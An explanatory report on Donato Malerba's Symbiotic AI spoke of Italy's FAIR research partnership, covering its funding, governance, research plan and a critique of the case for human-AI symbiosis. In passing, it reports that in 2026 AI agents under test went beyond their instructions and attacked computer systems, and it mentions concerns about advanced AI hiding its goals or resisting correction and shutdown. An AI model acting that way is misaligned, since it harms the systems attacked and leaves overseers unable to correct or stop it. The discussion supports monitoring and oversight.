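# Donato Malerba and the Symbiotic AI spoke of Italy's FAIR partnership

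## What is the Symbiotic AI spoke, and what is Malerba's role in it?

Donato Malerba is a professor of computer science at the University of Bari Aldo Moro and the scientific lead of a research programme called "Symbiotic AI". The name refers to artificial intelligence designed to work with people towards a shared goal, with each adapting to and understanding the other. The programme is Spoke 6 of the ten programmes, or "spokes", in Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), an Italian national partnership for basic AI research that began work in January 2023 with a three-year grant. (The partnership is unrelated to the FAIR data principles, which are guidelines for sharing research data.)

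### The partnership and its money

FAIR's money comes from the PNRR, Italy's National Recovery and Resilience Plan, which the European Union finances through its NextGenerationEU fund. One line of the plan supports "extended partnerships". Università di Bari's *Bando a Cascata*, the spoke's 2024 call for proposals from companies, defines these as interdisciplinary programmes run by wide networks of universities, public research bodies and other organisations. Among other funding conditions, each partnership had to hire at least 100 new fixed-term researchers by mid-2025, with at least 40% of the contracts going to women.

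The ministry required a "hub and spoke" structure. *The newly established "Fair" foundation will manage 114 million from the PNRR* (Fondazione Bruno Kessler [FBK], 2023) explains that the hub is the legal entity that manages the whole partnership, while the spokes are the universities or research organisations that coordinate the research. FAIR's hub is a foundation in Pisa, on the campus of the National Research Council (CNR), the public body that proposed the partnership. FBK, a research institute in Trento that leads Spoke 2, counted 25 partners and 350 researchers at the launch. Official lists have 27 names because they include two other members of the foundation.

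The ten spokes cover human-centred, integrative, resilient, adaptive, high-quality, symbiotic, edge and exascale (computing on small local devices and on very large supercomputers), pervasive, green-aware and bio-socio-cognitive AI. The themes overlap. MUR's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research (hereafter FAIR)*, a summary sheet from the Ministry of University and Research, groups Spokes 1, 6 and 8 as work on collaboration between people and AI, so Bari's spoke was one of three on that subject.

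The same sheet gives FAIR's total cost as €122.04 million and the public grant as €114.49 million. About 40% of the grant, €45.4 million, was for cascade calls. In these competitions, a spoke awards part of its grant to universities, research bodies or companies outside the original partnership. The grant figure is reliable, since Bari's call for companies gives the same amount to the cent. The total cost is less certain, because the ministry took its figures from an award decree that it had not yet adopted. Università di Bari's *Decreto n. 2418*, which cites the adopted decree, gives a total cost of €116.58 million.

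It is harder to say how much of this went to Spoke 6, because the ministry's sheet does not divide the grant by spoke. The nearest public figure is the University of Bari's own share, which Università di Bari's *Decreto n. 2543* (2024) gives as €10,111,265.05. This excludes the share of the spoke's other founding member, the National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN). INFN also works in Spokes 8 and 10, so even its full FAIR grant would not be enough to work out the spoke's total. Still, the order of magnitude looks right for an ordinary spoke. FBK reported €10 million over three years for Spoke 2, and an even split of the whole grant would give each spoke about €11.4 million.

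Bari's two cascade calls offered €2,080,894.62 to universities and research bodies in January 2024 and €1,375,702.58 to companies that March, or about €3.46 million in all. The decrees do not specify whether the €10.1 million includes this sum. If it does, Bari set aside roughly a third of its grant for outsiders.

### From the 2022 call to the end of the grant

The ministry opened the competition for extended partnerships on 15 March 2022 and awarded FAIR its grant on 11 October. Research formally began on 2 January 2023. On 16 March, the foundation and Spoke 6 signed the agreement that governs their relations.

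Sources disagree about when the partnership ended. DIATI's *FAIR*, a project page from a department of the Politecnico di Torino, gives 30 November 2025 as the completion date. IVU Laboratory's *FAIR WP 6.1*, from the Bari group that runs one of the spoke's lines of research, gives 31 December. The best official date is 1 January 2026, which appears at the top of Università di Bari's *Descrizione progetto e tematiche finanziabili*, the annex to the company call, and fits the 36-month term in its *Bando a Cascata* for universities. Both documents accompany calls from 2024, however, so the partnership may have been extended later. I3P's *General Conference FAIR 2025* (2025), an announcement from the Turin start-up incubator that worked with FAIR, says only that the project would end "in early 2026".

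FAIR held its final conference in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025. Fondazione FAIR's *Preliminary Agenda* (2025) lists five speakers from the University of Bari, including Rosa Lanzilotti on legally compliant symbiotic AI and Francesca Alessandra Lisi on machine ethics. It does not list Malerba. Because the agenda is preliminary, it is weak evidence of who attended, but it suggests that his colleagues presented most of the spoke's work there.

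The last morning of the conference included a session on FAIR after the PNRR, with the foundation's president, Giuseppe De Pietro, and professors from Bologna, Catania, Trento and Milan. The foundation can legally continue after the grant ends. Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR* describes its purpose as carrying out AI projects under the PNRR "and any subsequent funding", and the original proposal included a plan to sustain the hub by offering services. On 22 December 2025, after the conference but before the grant's official end, FBK's *AI for the future of Italy* reported that the foundation "continues its role as a national infrastructure" for AI, without naming a funder or a budget. The report is evidence that the foundation meant to carry on, but it remains unclear what the foundation has done in 2026 and who has funded it.

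### The university leads, and Malerba leads the science

The University of Bari formally leads the spoke. It signed the agreement with the foundation, issues the calls, and is the public body that pays out the grants. Its rector signs the decrees. Malerba, who works at the university, is responsible for the project's scientific side. *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale* ("Rethinking artificial intelligence"; Malerba, 2025), a short paper for the May 2025 conference of Italy's research network GARR, lists him in its author's note as *responsabile scientifico*, or scientific lead, of Spoke 6. His title in the university's decrees is head of the FAIR project at Bari.

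The decrees probably give the wrong date for that appointment. They cite rector's decree no. 406 of 31 December 2023, almost a year after the research began. But Bari's decree numbers appear to restart each year, and they had passed 2,600 by 5 July 2024, so no. 406 would fall near the end of January. "December" is likely a slip for "January", which would date the appointment to the start of the project, as one would expect.

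Malerba came to the post from data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. According to SMASH's *Donato Malerba*, a profile from a Slovenian research fellowship programme, Malerba leads Bari's research group on Knowledge Discovery and Data Engineering. Malerba headed the university's computer science department from 2015 to 2022 and, from 2014 to 2021, directed the national big data laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computer science that is a member of FAIR. In 2015 and 2016, Malerba sat on the boards of the Big Data Value Association, a European body, and the EU's public-private partnership on big data.

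This experience of running large data projects with many partners suits much of the work of leading a spoke. It less obviously suits a programme whose central question, according to the annex to the company call, is how to design AI using the methods of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Lanzilotti, whose laboratory does specialise in that field, leads the spoke's research on design. The annex names four "scientific principals" for the company call: Malerba, Giovanni Semeraro and Donato Impedovo from Bari, and Domenico Elia from INFN.

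Malerba's own decisions are visible mainly in the cascade calls. Under their rules, the head of the project at Bari picks the experts who judge the proposals. Each panel has three experts, one from Bari and two from elsewhere. Malerba submitted names for the universities' call on 29 May 2024 and for the company call on 24 June, both times from a shortlist that FAIR supplied. According to Università di Bari's *Decreto n. 2609* (2024), when Lisi withdrew from the panel on ethics, Malerba named Antonio Carnevale, a researcher in Bari's humanities department, as the replacement.

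Malerba also took the Bari seat on three of the eleven panels, those on legal design, big data computing and medium-sized company pilots. The rules allowed this, and it is not evidence of misconduct. Members were unpaid and had to declare that they had no conflict of interest, and Malerba had one vote among three. But he led the programme, chose the judges and was one of them, and the main checks were FAIR's shortlist and the outside majority.

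The documents do not show who drafted the research objectives, who divided the money between them, or how any panel member scored a proposal, so Malerba's title alone does not justify personal credit or blame for the spoke's scientific choices. The universities' call had nine objectives, and the decree of June 2024 mentions all nine but appoints panels for only eight. The decree does not explain why there is no panel for the remaining objective, which concerns making AI systems understandable.

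### From two partners to twenty

Spoke 6 began with two members, the University of Bari and INFN. By May 2025, Malerba counted six universities, one national research body (evidently INFN) and thirteen companies, with nineteen funded projects. The spoke grew through the cascade calls, which excluded organisations that already belonged to FAIR.

Malerba's slides for *Ripensare l'intelligenza artificiale*, from the talk that goes with the paper, name eighteen projects and twelve companies, one short of the paper's count in each case. Eight of the projects belong to companies, exactly the number that Bari had planned to fund:

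| Project | Companies |
|---|---|
| COBIAS | Fincons, G-Nous Tech |
| SICURA | Qwince Innovation, Dahlia |
| JMHR | Youbiquo, Tera |
| SYMAIBOT | Martec, Logogramma |
| GAINRISE | Kebula |
| SAI4EO | Planetek Italia |
| SKAI | EKA |
| VASARI | MTM Project |

The call funded only work done in southern Italy, so these pilots also served the PNRR's regional aims. FAIR as a whole had to direct 41% of its grant to the south.

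The other ten projects on the slides are SymbAH, EmotIKON, ePANSA, e-Def-AI, DELTA-CORE, ADAPTIVE-AI, PR-VAI, GANDEEP, HARMONISE and JT-RAIL. The numbers match less well here, because the universities' call drew ten applications but offered to fund only one project for each of its nine objectives. Either Bari funded more projects than it had first planned, or some of the ten did not come through this call. The 2024 decrees do not show which, because they appoint the judges but do not name the winners.

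For the same reason, only some of the six universities can be named. Bari is presumably one of them. Foggia is another, since its board dealt with a cash advance for PR-VAI in December 2024 (Università di Foggia, 2025). Salento, in Lecce, is a third. A notice from Università del Salento concerns research grants on a project funded under Bari's January 2024 call, including one for work on AI in data engineering and on tools to check whether data are fair. The decrees do not name the other three, and the panel members' home universities do not help identify them, because those members were there to judge the proposals.

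The newcomers also joined late. Bari appointed its panels in June and July 2024, halfway through the three years, so even a team that signed its contract the next day would have had about eighteen months before the official end date. Foggia was still arranging its cash advance with barely a year left.

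## What does Malerba mean by symbiotic AI, and does the argument hold?

Malerba set out the public case for symbiotic AI in May 2025, in the short GARR paper and the accompanying talk. He argues that researchers have long tried to build AI that works alone, that such AI has serious limits, and that they should therefore build AI that works with people. Much of his criticism is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

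### The case against autonomy

Malerba defines autonomous AI by its aim, which is for the agent to reach its goal effectively and accurately. Interaction with people is irrelevant to that aim. Self-driving cars are among the most visible examples. Malerba places newer "agentic" systems, which pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention, in the same tradition.

Malerba first attributes researchers' preference for autonomy to their methods. In supervised learning, a model generalises from examples without further instructions, and in reinforcement learning, it improves by acting and receiving rewards. Industry favoured autonomous systems because they promise lower labour costs and companies can copy them on a large scale. Both preferences rested on a Cartesian view of the mind as logical calculation, separate from the body and its surroundings, which made it seem reasonable to build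 intelligence in isolation.

Autonomy also makes news. Malerba's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which according to the slides beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue won a game that year but lost the match. The usual date for its victory is 1997, as given in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026).

Malerba first argues that full autonomy is often an illusion, because even advanced systems depend on data that people have labelled and on choices that reflect human values. That is true of how a system is made, but Malerba's definition concerns how it operates, and a car that learned from human labels can still drive without a driver. The hidden labour is therefore a weak reason to think that the system cannot work alone, though it is a good reason to hold people responsible for what the system does.

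The next complaint is that people cannot easily see how a model trained on data reaches its decisions, so they struggle to check them or assign responsibility for errors. That is fair, but a model that only advises a doctor can be just as opaque as one that acts by itself. The complaint supports better explanations, whoever makes the final decision.

Malerba's other criticisms apply more directly to machines working alone. People who are shut out of a decision cannot step in when something goes wrong. A system may fail in situations unlike those in its training. It may also work perfectly in a technical sense and still produce results that conflict with social norms, ethical principles or people's actual needs. And it cannot negotiate meaning when something is ambiguous, as people constantly do with one another. These criticisms are plausible, but Malerba cites no study for any of them.

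### The alternative and its promised benefits

Malerba's alternative is a mixed team in which people and AI agents learn from and adapt to each other. The AI needs a "computational theory of mind", the ability to model what people know, believe and intend, and to use that model to reason about their actions. The people must be able to understand the AI's decisions, aims and constraints. A team could therefore get the right answer without being symbiotic, if its members did not understand the reasons for that answer.

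This requires much more than a person who approves a machine's output, and Malerba claims that future AI *must* be symbiotic, or it risks being misaligned with people's values, needs and expectations. The limits of autonomy do not establish that "must", because there is at least one other option, a powerful tool under close human control, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) explains that Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so one system can be high on both. For example, a digital camera automates light sensing and image stabilisation without needing a theory of the photographer's mind, and it leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

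Mutual adaptation would not guarantee alignment either, because the system can adapt to the user's prejudices, and the user may come to want whatever the system is good at providing.

Malerba ends with five benefits of symbiotic AI but gives a real argument for only one, greater transparency and control. People who can follow a system's reasoning are better placed to correct it, provided the explanations work. His argument about jobs is incomplete. Symbiotic AI by definition supports people instead of replacing them, but employers don't have to follow that definition, and Malerba has already named lower labour costs as a reason why industry wants autonomy. The paper also says symbiotic AI can ease the *fear* of replacement, while the slides say it can mitigate job losses.

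Malerba merely asserts the other three benefits, which are less bias and discrimination, better privacy and security, and responsible innovation. A mixed team may not discriminate less than a machine alone. Tong describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people showed bias in how they used algorithmic risk assessments. Privacy could get worse, since a system that interprets its user's emotions and intentions from text, audio and video has to collect more data about that person.

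Malerba ends the talk by cautioning that the work remains far from "other visions" of symbiotic AI, which the slide's text does not name. The slide's heading roughly means "symbiotic, yes, but let's not exaggerate". The text suggests that Malerba used "symbiotic" in a modest sense.

### The chess evidence

Malerba's one piece of evidence that mixed teams do better comes from freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers, or anyone else, during a game. Citing an article by David De Cremer and Kasparov, Malerba writes that the winners were people and machines combined, rather than either alone. The slides date this to 2005.

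ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) confirms the surprising result. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, though they were about 1,000 rating points weaker than some of the grandmasters they faced. Both entries of Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

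But the amateurs' opponent in the final, the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, was also working with computers and with another strong player. The amateurs' 2.5 to 1.5 win therefore showed one way of using computers beating another over four games, not a team beating a machine. Hydra's early exit is better evidence for Malerba, though it comes from only one tournament.

The winners' account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), describes what they added to the engines' analysis. They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each player then investigated different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each program judged certain kinds of position, and they tried to overcome the "horizon effect", an engine's failure to detect consequences beyond the depth of its search. At one point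 in the decisive third game, almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. Cramton and Stephen moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to put his own queen on a poor square to advance his central pawns, which they thought was his only sensible strategy. They supervised several tools skilfully, but the programs had no model of what the two players were thinking, so even this success was not symbiosis as Malerba defines it.

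The advantage was soon in doubt. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported on the sixth event of the series, which had 112 participants. An engine running alone on 32 processors won the main tournament, and five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing without human help. The amateurs' team, ZackS, came 54th. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that human–machine teams, known as "centaurs", still consistently took first place in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. That is compatible with Nickel's report, which covers the qualifying stage and not the final.

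It is harder to establish whether human help still improves a chess engine. The best place to look is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of plus 12, long before there were strong engines. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th with four wins and twelve draws, in a final where 87% of games were drawn. Ljubicic attributed success to having the time and patience to feed the computer better ideas than one's opponent does. Edwards (2023), another world correspondence champion, calls it a fantasy that anyone with an engine on a laptop could draw with these players, and argues that the game still takes a huge amount of human time.

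Champions have an interest in saying so, though they also know the work best. The draws don't show whether human help matters, because both sides have an engine and a skilled person. Draws would be common if human help had become worthless, but also if both players helped equally well. A proper test would have the same engine play with and without a person, under the same conditions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated something close to that. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against the program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. Where the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. The team scored about 50% with a strong chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager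 trained only to recognise which partner to trust. With an idealised manager that could simulate how the game would continue, it scored 80%.

The gains shrank as Leela got stronger. In the two most unequal pairings, neither practical manager could make the team better than Leela alone, although the idealised manager still could. So a much weaker partner may have something useful to contribute, but it is very hard to find the few moves where it does. No people took part and neither partner searched ahead, so this is a result about a model of centaur chess, but it suggests why a 2005 finding may not carry over to engines that are now far stronger than any person.

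Direct evidence is scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and AI complement each other. None of the seven involved a language model.

### Experiments on human–AI teams

There is much more evidence outside chess. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A team shows "augmentation" if it beats people working alone. It shows "synergy", which Malerba's chess example needs, only if it also beats AI alone.

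Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. Against whichever of the two was better alone, they lost by 0.23. That average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Team against the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
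|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for Malerba. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they scored 69%. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, more tasks will move into the bottom row as AI improves, unless people get better at judging when to trust it.

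Teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. But the evidence on creation tasks is thin. The estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero, so Tong goes too far in calling those results unambiguously positive.

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on 420 papers about generative systems and found the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less secure because only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and extraction, with only small human checks. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the idea of complementary partners,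 although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the gain.

Explanations are central to Malerba's proposal, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone, but this doesn't show that people with AI outperformed the AI alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without such feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, though the interval for the gain ran from −0.18 to +0.48.

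The best defence of Malerba in the recent literature is that the typical experiment gave people little chance to learn anything about their partner. Symbiosis is supposed to involve mutual learning, but the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no feedback. The negative averages therefore neither refute nor support symbiotic AI as Malerba defines it. Berger and colleagues found only a correlation between studies, none of which had varied feedback experimentally.

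A person who catches a few very serious errors may also be worth including even if the AI is more accurate overall. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples. Studies in specific fields have not yet established how often this happens. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human–AI teams, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

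### Autonomy in late 2026

Recent results count strongly against Malerba's claim that autonomous AI is fragile in new situations. AI agents now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. AI cannot simply copy the solution to an open problem from its training data. Agents still fail in odd ways, especially at open-ended work whose results are hard to check, but unfamiliarity alone is no longer a good reason to expect failure.

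The worry about oversight has held up much better. In 2026, agents under test went outside their instructions and attacked computer systems, and people need to be able to step in when that happens. The attacks support the case for monitoring, restricted access and a reliable way to stop an agent. They do not show that the agent and its overseer must adapt to each other, and an overseer who has come to see the agent as a partner might be slower to intervene.

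### From Licklider to a problem with the word

The idea is much older than FAIR. In 1960 the American computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which proposed a close partnership between people and computers as two dissimilar organisms. As Tong describes it, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work that prepared the way for decisions. Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. Malerba's paper does not cite Licklider, but it describes a similar partnership without the fixed division of labour. In his version, the AI also has to model its partner's mind, and both sides change as they work.

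Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and researchers inside the spoke have asked whether it fits AI. In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024) start from Aristotle's distinction between living things, which move and grow from a principle of their own, and artefacts, which someone else has to move. Modern AI blurs this line because it can learn and improve. But Carnevale and colleagues argue that it does not do so for its own good and has no drive to go on existing. They think this gap may be impossible to close.

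The objection applies to Malerba's claim as well as his wording. In his slides, he promises "mutually advantageous" relationships, but it is hard to see what could count as an advantage for something with no purposes. If only the people need to benefit, Shneiderman's word, "tool", would do as well.

If symbiosis is a relationship between two intelligences, whether people can live in symbiosis with machines depends on what counts as intelligence. If any organised problem-solving is enough, people already live in symbiosis with their phones. If intelligence requires something like an animal's brain, symbiosis won't be possible until robots are much more capable. And if it requires human traits such as self-consciousness, symbiosis is either science fiction or a very distant prospect.

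Carnevale and colleagues respond by giving up the search for a biological foundation. They argue that people and machines construct symbiosis through their interactions, and that it "in essence, does not exist" as a property of the machine. In their view, the term works like one of Max Weber's "ideal types", a deliberately simplified concept that helps researchers analyse a messy social reality. The main advantage of this constructivist answer is that the definition can change with technology and society. It also leads an assessor to trace responsibility through the chain of choices people make in designing and using the system, instead of asking whether the person or the machine holds control.

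To make this practical, the paper proposes describing each system along five dimensions: the AI model, the kind of symbiosis, the data, whether the system is proportionate to its purpose, and who is responsible for it. It leaves out the detailed questions for each dimension and doesn't apply the method to an actual system. It ends with plans to bring in legal scholars, turn broad principles into operational definitions and partly automate compliance checks.

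Malerba cites this constructivist view with approval, as a frame for AI that "co-evolves" with people. The view does make the word "symbiosis" defensible. But if symbiosis is whatever people and machines construct together, and its definition should stay open, then "AI must be symbiotic" no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Someone still has to say how much mutual understanding is enough and how to measure it.

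The two papers also differ on control. Malerba promises that symbiosis will give people more control. Carnevale and colleagues describe a genuinely symbiotic system as one in which the machine may take control, amending decisions or directly intervening in them in real time. They add that the person and the machine each keep some control over the other, but they do not say which prevails when the two disagree.

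## What did the spoke set out to research?

Malerba divides the spoke's research into five challenges: design, understanding people, using human input, infrastructure and trust. The first four have one work package each. Trust has three, because he holds that people can cooperate with an AI system only if its decisions are understandable, acceptable and sustainable.

The sums below come from the cascade call that Università di Bari issued to other universities and research bodies in January 2024. The call had nine objectives because Bari split two packages in half.

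| Challenge | Work package | Money offered |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | WP6.1, design | €130,894.60 |
| Understanding people | WP6.2, human understanding | €300,000 |
| Human input as a resource | WP6.3, user input | €300,000 |
| Trust and transparency | WP6.4, understandability | €300,000 |
| Trust and transparency | WP6.5, acceptability | €350,000 (half legal, half ethical) |
| Trust and transparency | WP6.6, sustainability | €200,000 |
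| Infrastructure and scale | WP6.7, computing | €500,000 (half large datasets, half edge computing) |
| Total | | €2,080,894.60 |

### Designing for people and understanding them

WP6.1 is about moving designers' attention from the algorithm to the people who will use it. It uses human-centred design, in which future users take part at every stage, from deciding what a system should do to testing it. Bari asked applicants for new forms of interaction that give users control and explanations they can easily follow. Applicants also had to draw on psychological studies to measure how users regulate their emotions, and to try out their ideas in a field such as healthcare or cultural heritage.

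A successful design would make people better at a task while leaving them in charge of the system. Carnevale and colleagues took a less strict position on human control, in which the machine may sometimes take over.

WP6.2 concerns what people mean and who they are. Human signals are multimodal, meaning they come through several channels at once. A person may agree in words but sound doubtful, and a system that reads only the transcript will miss the doubt. Amodio, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) set out a detailed plan for this package in *Human Understanding Capabilities of Symbiotic AI systems in FAIR*.

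The researchers proposed working out what a signal means by combining structured information that people have recorded outside the model, such as a database of places and their relationships, with what a language model learns about words from its training texts. They would represent words, images and other signals as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when their meanings are similar. They also wanted to adapt language models to less widely spoken languages.

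The system would build a model of each user by extracting preferences and needs from conversations and predicting traits such as personality, then tailor its recommendations. In their slides, Amodio and colleagues also include data from social networks and internet-connected sensors, which people may not realise they are providing. The researchers promise "an appropriate level of privacy and transparency" for these user models but do not specify that level.

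The rest of the plan fits the spoke's theme less closely. One group of mathematicians would look for better ways to detect outliers, data points that don't fit the general pattern, and to compress large tables of data without losing what matters. They would also study neural networks based on differential equations. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can update its internal state *h* by the rule *h* (new) = *h* (old) + *f*(*h* (old)). This has the same form as one step in the simplest numerical method for solving d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*), so the mathematics of such equations might help make recurrent networks more stable on long sequences. The paper also claims that recurrent networks outperform other kinds on sequences, which was already out of date in 2023. GPT-3 and BERT, the language models it praises, are not recurrent.

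Another group planned to scan volunteers' brains before, during and after a memory task to see whether people who remember more use different parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The plan does not explain how the results would help an AI system understand its user.

The slides assign 156 person-months to eleven people. Two junior researchers would supply 72 of these by working full time for three years, and the others would contribute six to twelve months each.

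A successful WP6.2 system would give people with different needs different help, even if they asked the same question. That falls short of the computational theory of mind that Malerba calls essential. Preferences and personality are useful to know, but a theory of mind also has to represent a person's beliefs, including false ones. None of the seven work packages is devoted to that problem. The closest topics are the models of human behaviour in WP6.1 and the attention to users' mental models in WP6.4.

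### Learning from people and explaining the result

The third challenge is to use what people tell a system even when their input is, as Malerba puts it, incomplete or uncertain. WP6.3 proposed doing this with hybrid systems, in which one part learns statistical patterns from data and the other reasons with explicit facts and rules.

The facts are often stored in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link joins two things by a named relationship, such as "aspirin – treats – headache". These graphs are incomplete and contain errors because building them is complex and partly automatic, as Barile (2025) explains in *Neural-Semantic Methods for Link Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs*, a doctoral project that the spoke helped to fund. Link prediction estimates which missing facts are true. The leading methods turn each thing and each relationship into a vector. In one of the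 simplest, a fact is plausible if the vector for "aspirin" plus the vector for "treats" is close to the vector for "headache".

These methods are effective, but people can't tell from the vectors why a prediction was made. Barile gives the example of a predicted side effect of a drug. People would need to understand the prediction before using it to decide whether to fund research on the drug.

WP6.4 was to supply such reasons. Bari requested methods including counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have changed the result. Applicants also had to work on explanations for hybrid models, explanations in ordinary language, and dialogues in which a user could ask for further explanation.

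### An illustration: which patient to visit first

Suppose a nurse uses a decision-support system to choose which patients to visit this week. (The patient, drugs and numbers here are imaginary.) The knowledge graph contains four facts:

- Anna – takes – Drug A
- Drug A – belongs to – Class K
- Drug B – belongs to – Class K
- Drug B – causes – dizziness

The graph has no link between Drug A and dizziness. Because the two drugs are similar, link prediction gives the missing fact "Drug A causes dizziness" a probability of 0.8. The reasoning part checks this prediction against the system's existing knowledge. If that knowledge included a rule that skin creams never cause dizziness, and Drug A were a skin cream, the system should reject the prediction. Here there is no conflict, so the system keeps the prediction.

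The system recommends an urgent visit if a patient scores at least 6 on this formula:

score = 2 × (falls in the past year) + 3 × (probability that the patient's drug causes dizziness)

Anna's record shows one fall, so her score is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, and the system recommends waiting. But the nurse has heard from Anna's daughter about a second fall and adds it to the record. The score rises to 2 × 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the system now recommends a visit this week.

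The nurse asks why, and the system offers two counterfactuals. The score would have been 4.4 with one fall instead of two, or 5.8 if the probability that Drug A causes dizziness had been 0.6 instead of 0.8. Either change would have removed the urgent recommendation. The second counterfactual is more useful to the nurse because it shows that the recommendation depends on a guess about Drug A, which a pharmacist could check. The score would rise to 7 if the drug causes dizziness and fall to 4 if it does not.

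A successful WP6.3 system would handle the nurse's correction well and recognise when a correction is probably wrong. But the methods Bari required for this objective were link prediction and consistency checks, which correspond to the first part of the example, and a team could have delivered both methods without involving a user.

WP6.4 would succeed if the nurse could tell when to overrule the system. The counterfactuals help because anyone can test them by changing the number and running the formula again. An explanation in fluent prose is harder to test, since a language model may produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the score. The Bari researchers wanted explanations to promote trust, but trusting a wrong recommendation would make the nurse's decision worse.

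### Acceptability and "value alignment"

People may fully understand a system's decision and still object to it. WP6.5 deals with such objections, and Bari's call defines WP6.5's subject in terms familiar from AI safety: "Acceptability involves value alignment between AI and humans." *Acceptability of Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Lisi, Carnevale and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sentence.

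Both texts use the term fairly specifically, to cover people's need to understand AI decisions, algorithmic bias, privacy, conflicts between security and fundamental freedoms, and risks to safety and health. These are mostly questions about how organisations use AI and whom it may harm, and European law already addresses many of them.

In AI safety research, alignment more often means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers worry especially about advanced systems that might pursue goals of their own, conceal them or resist correction. Malerba's slides come closer to this sense when they list misalignment between a system's objectives and human values as a risk. But none of the spoke's nine objectives covered that problem. A project could therefore succeed at "value alignment" in the spoke's sense and reveal little about whether a highly capable agent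 would accept being switched off.

The legal and ethical teams shared the task of turning broad principles into rules that a developer can apply. If they succeeded, a developer could check a design against specific requirements instead of a general commitment to fairness. Bari told applicants to treat each AI application as a "socio-technical system" made up of the code, the data, the people responsible for it and the society in which it operates.

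Lisi and colleagues planned a machine that would learn ethical rules from cases. It would extract the facts of a case and present them to a person, who would judge whether an action was ethical. The machine would use that judgement to form a new rule or revise an old one, then show the rule to the person for correction. It could also point out errors in the person's reasoning. This is one of the programme's clearest proposals for the mutual learning that Malerba describes.

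They intended to test the model by its precision and recall. If the task is to spot unethical actions, precision is the share of actions flagged by the model that are in fact unethical, and recall is the share of all unethical actions that it flags. High scores would show that the model can recognise wrongdoing, but would not guarantee that an AI system using it would behave well. The team addressed this by putting the rules in a separate ethical and legal layer above the system's other decisions. Such a layer might stop a bad action whatever its cause, as long as the rules covered it.

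That condition is hard to meet. Lisi and colleagues argue that nobody can build a "general ethical AI" and that developers should work within one domain at a time, for example by using medical ethics for a medical system. This makes the problem more manageable, but it suits specialised software better than today's general-purpose assistants, which may move from medicine to law in one conversation.

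### Lower costs and suitable hardware

WP6.6 aims to reduce the human labour needed to train AI. Malerba counts the hand-labelling of training data as a sustainability issue, alongside computing power. One way to reduce this work is to learn from unlabelled data. For example, a model might train on 200 labelled medical scans, label the thousands of other scans it is most confident about, and then train again on the larger set. The risk is that it also learns from its own labelling mistakes.

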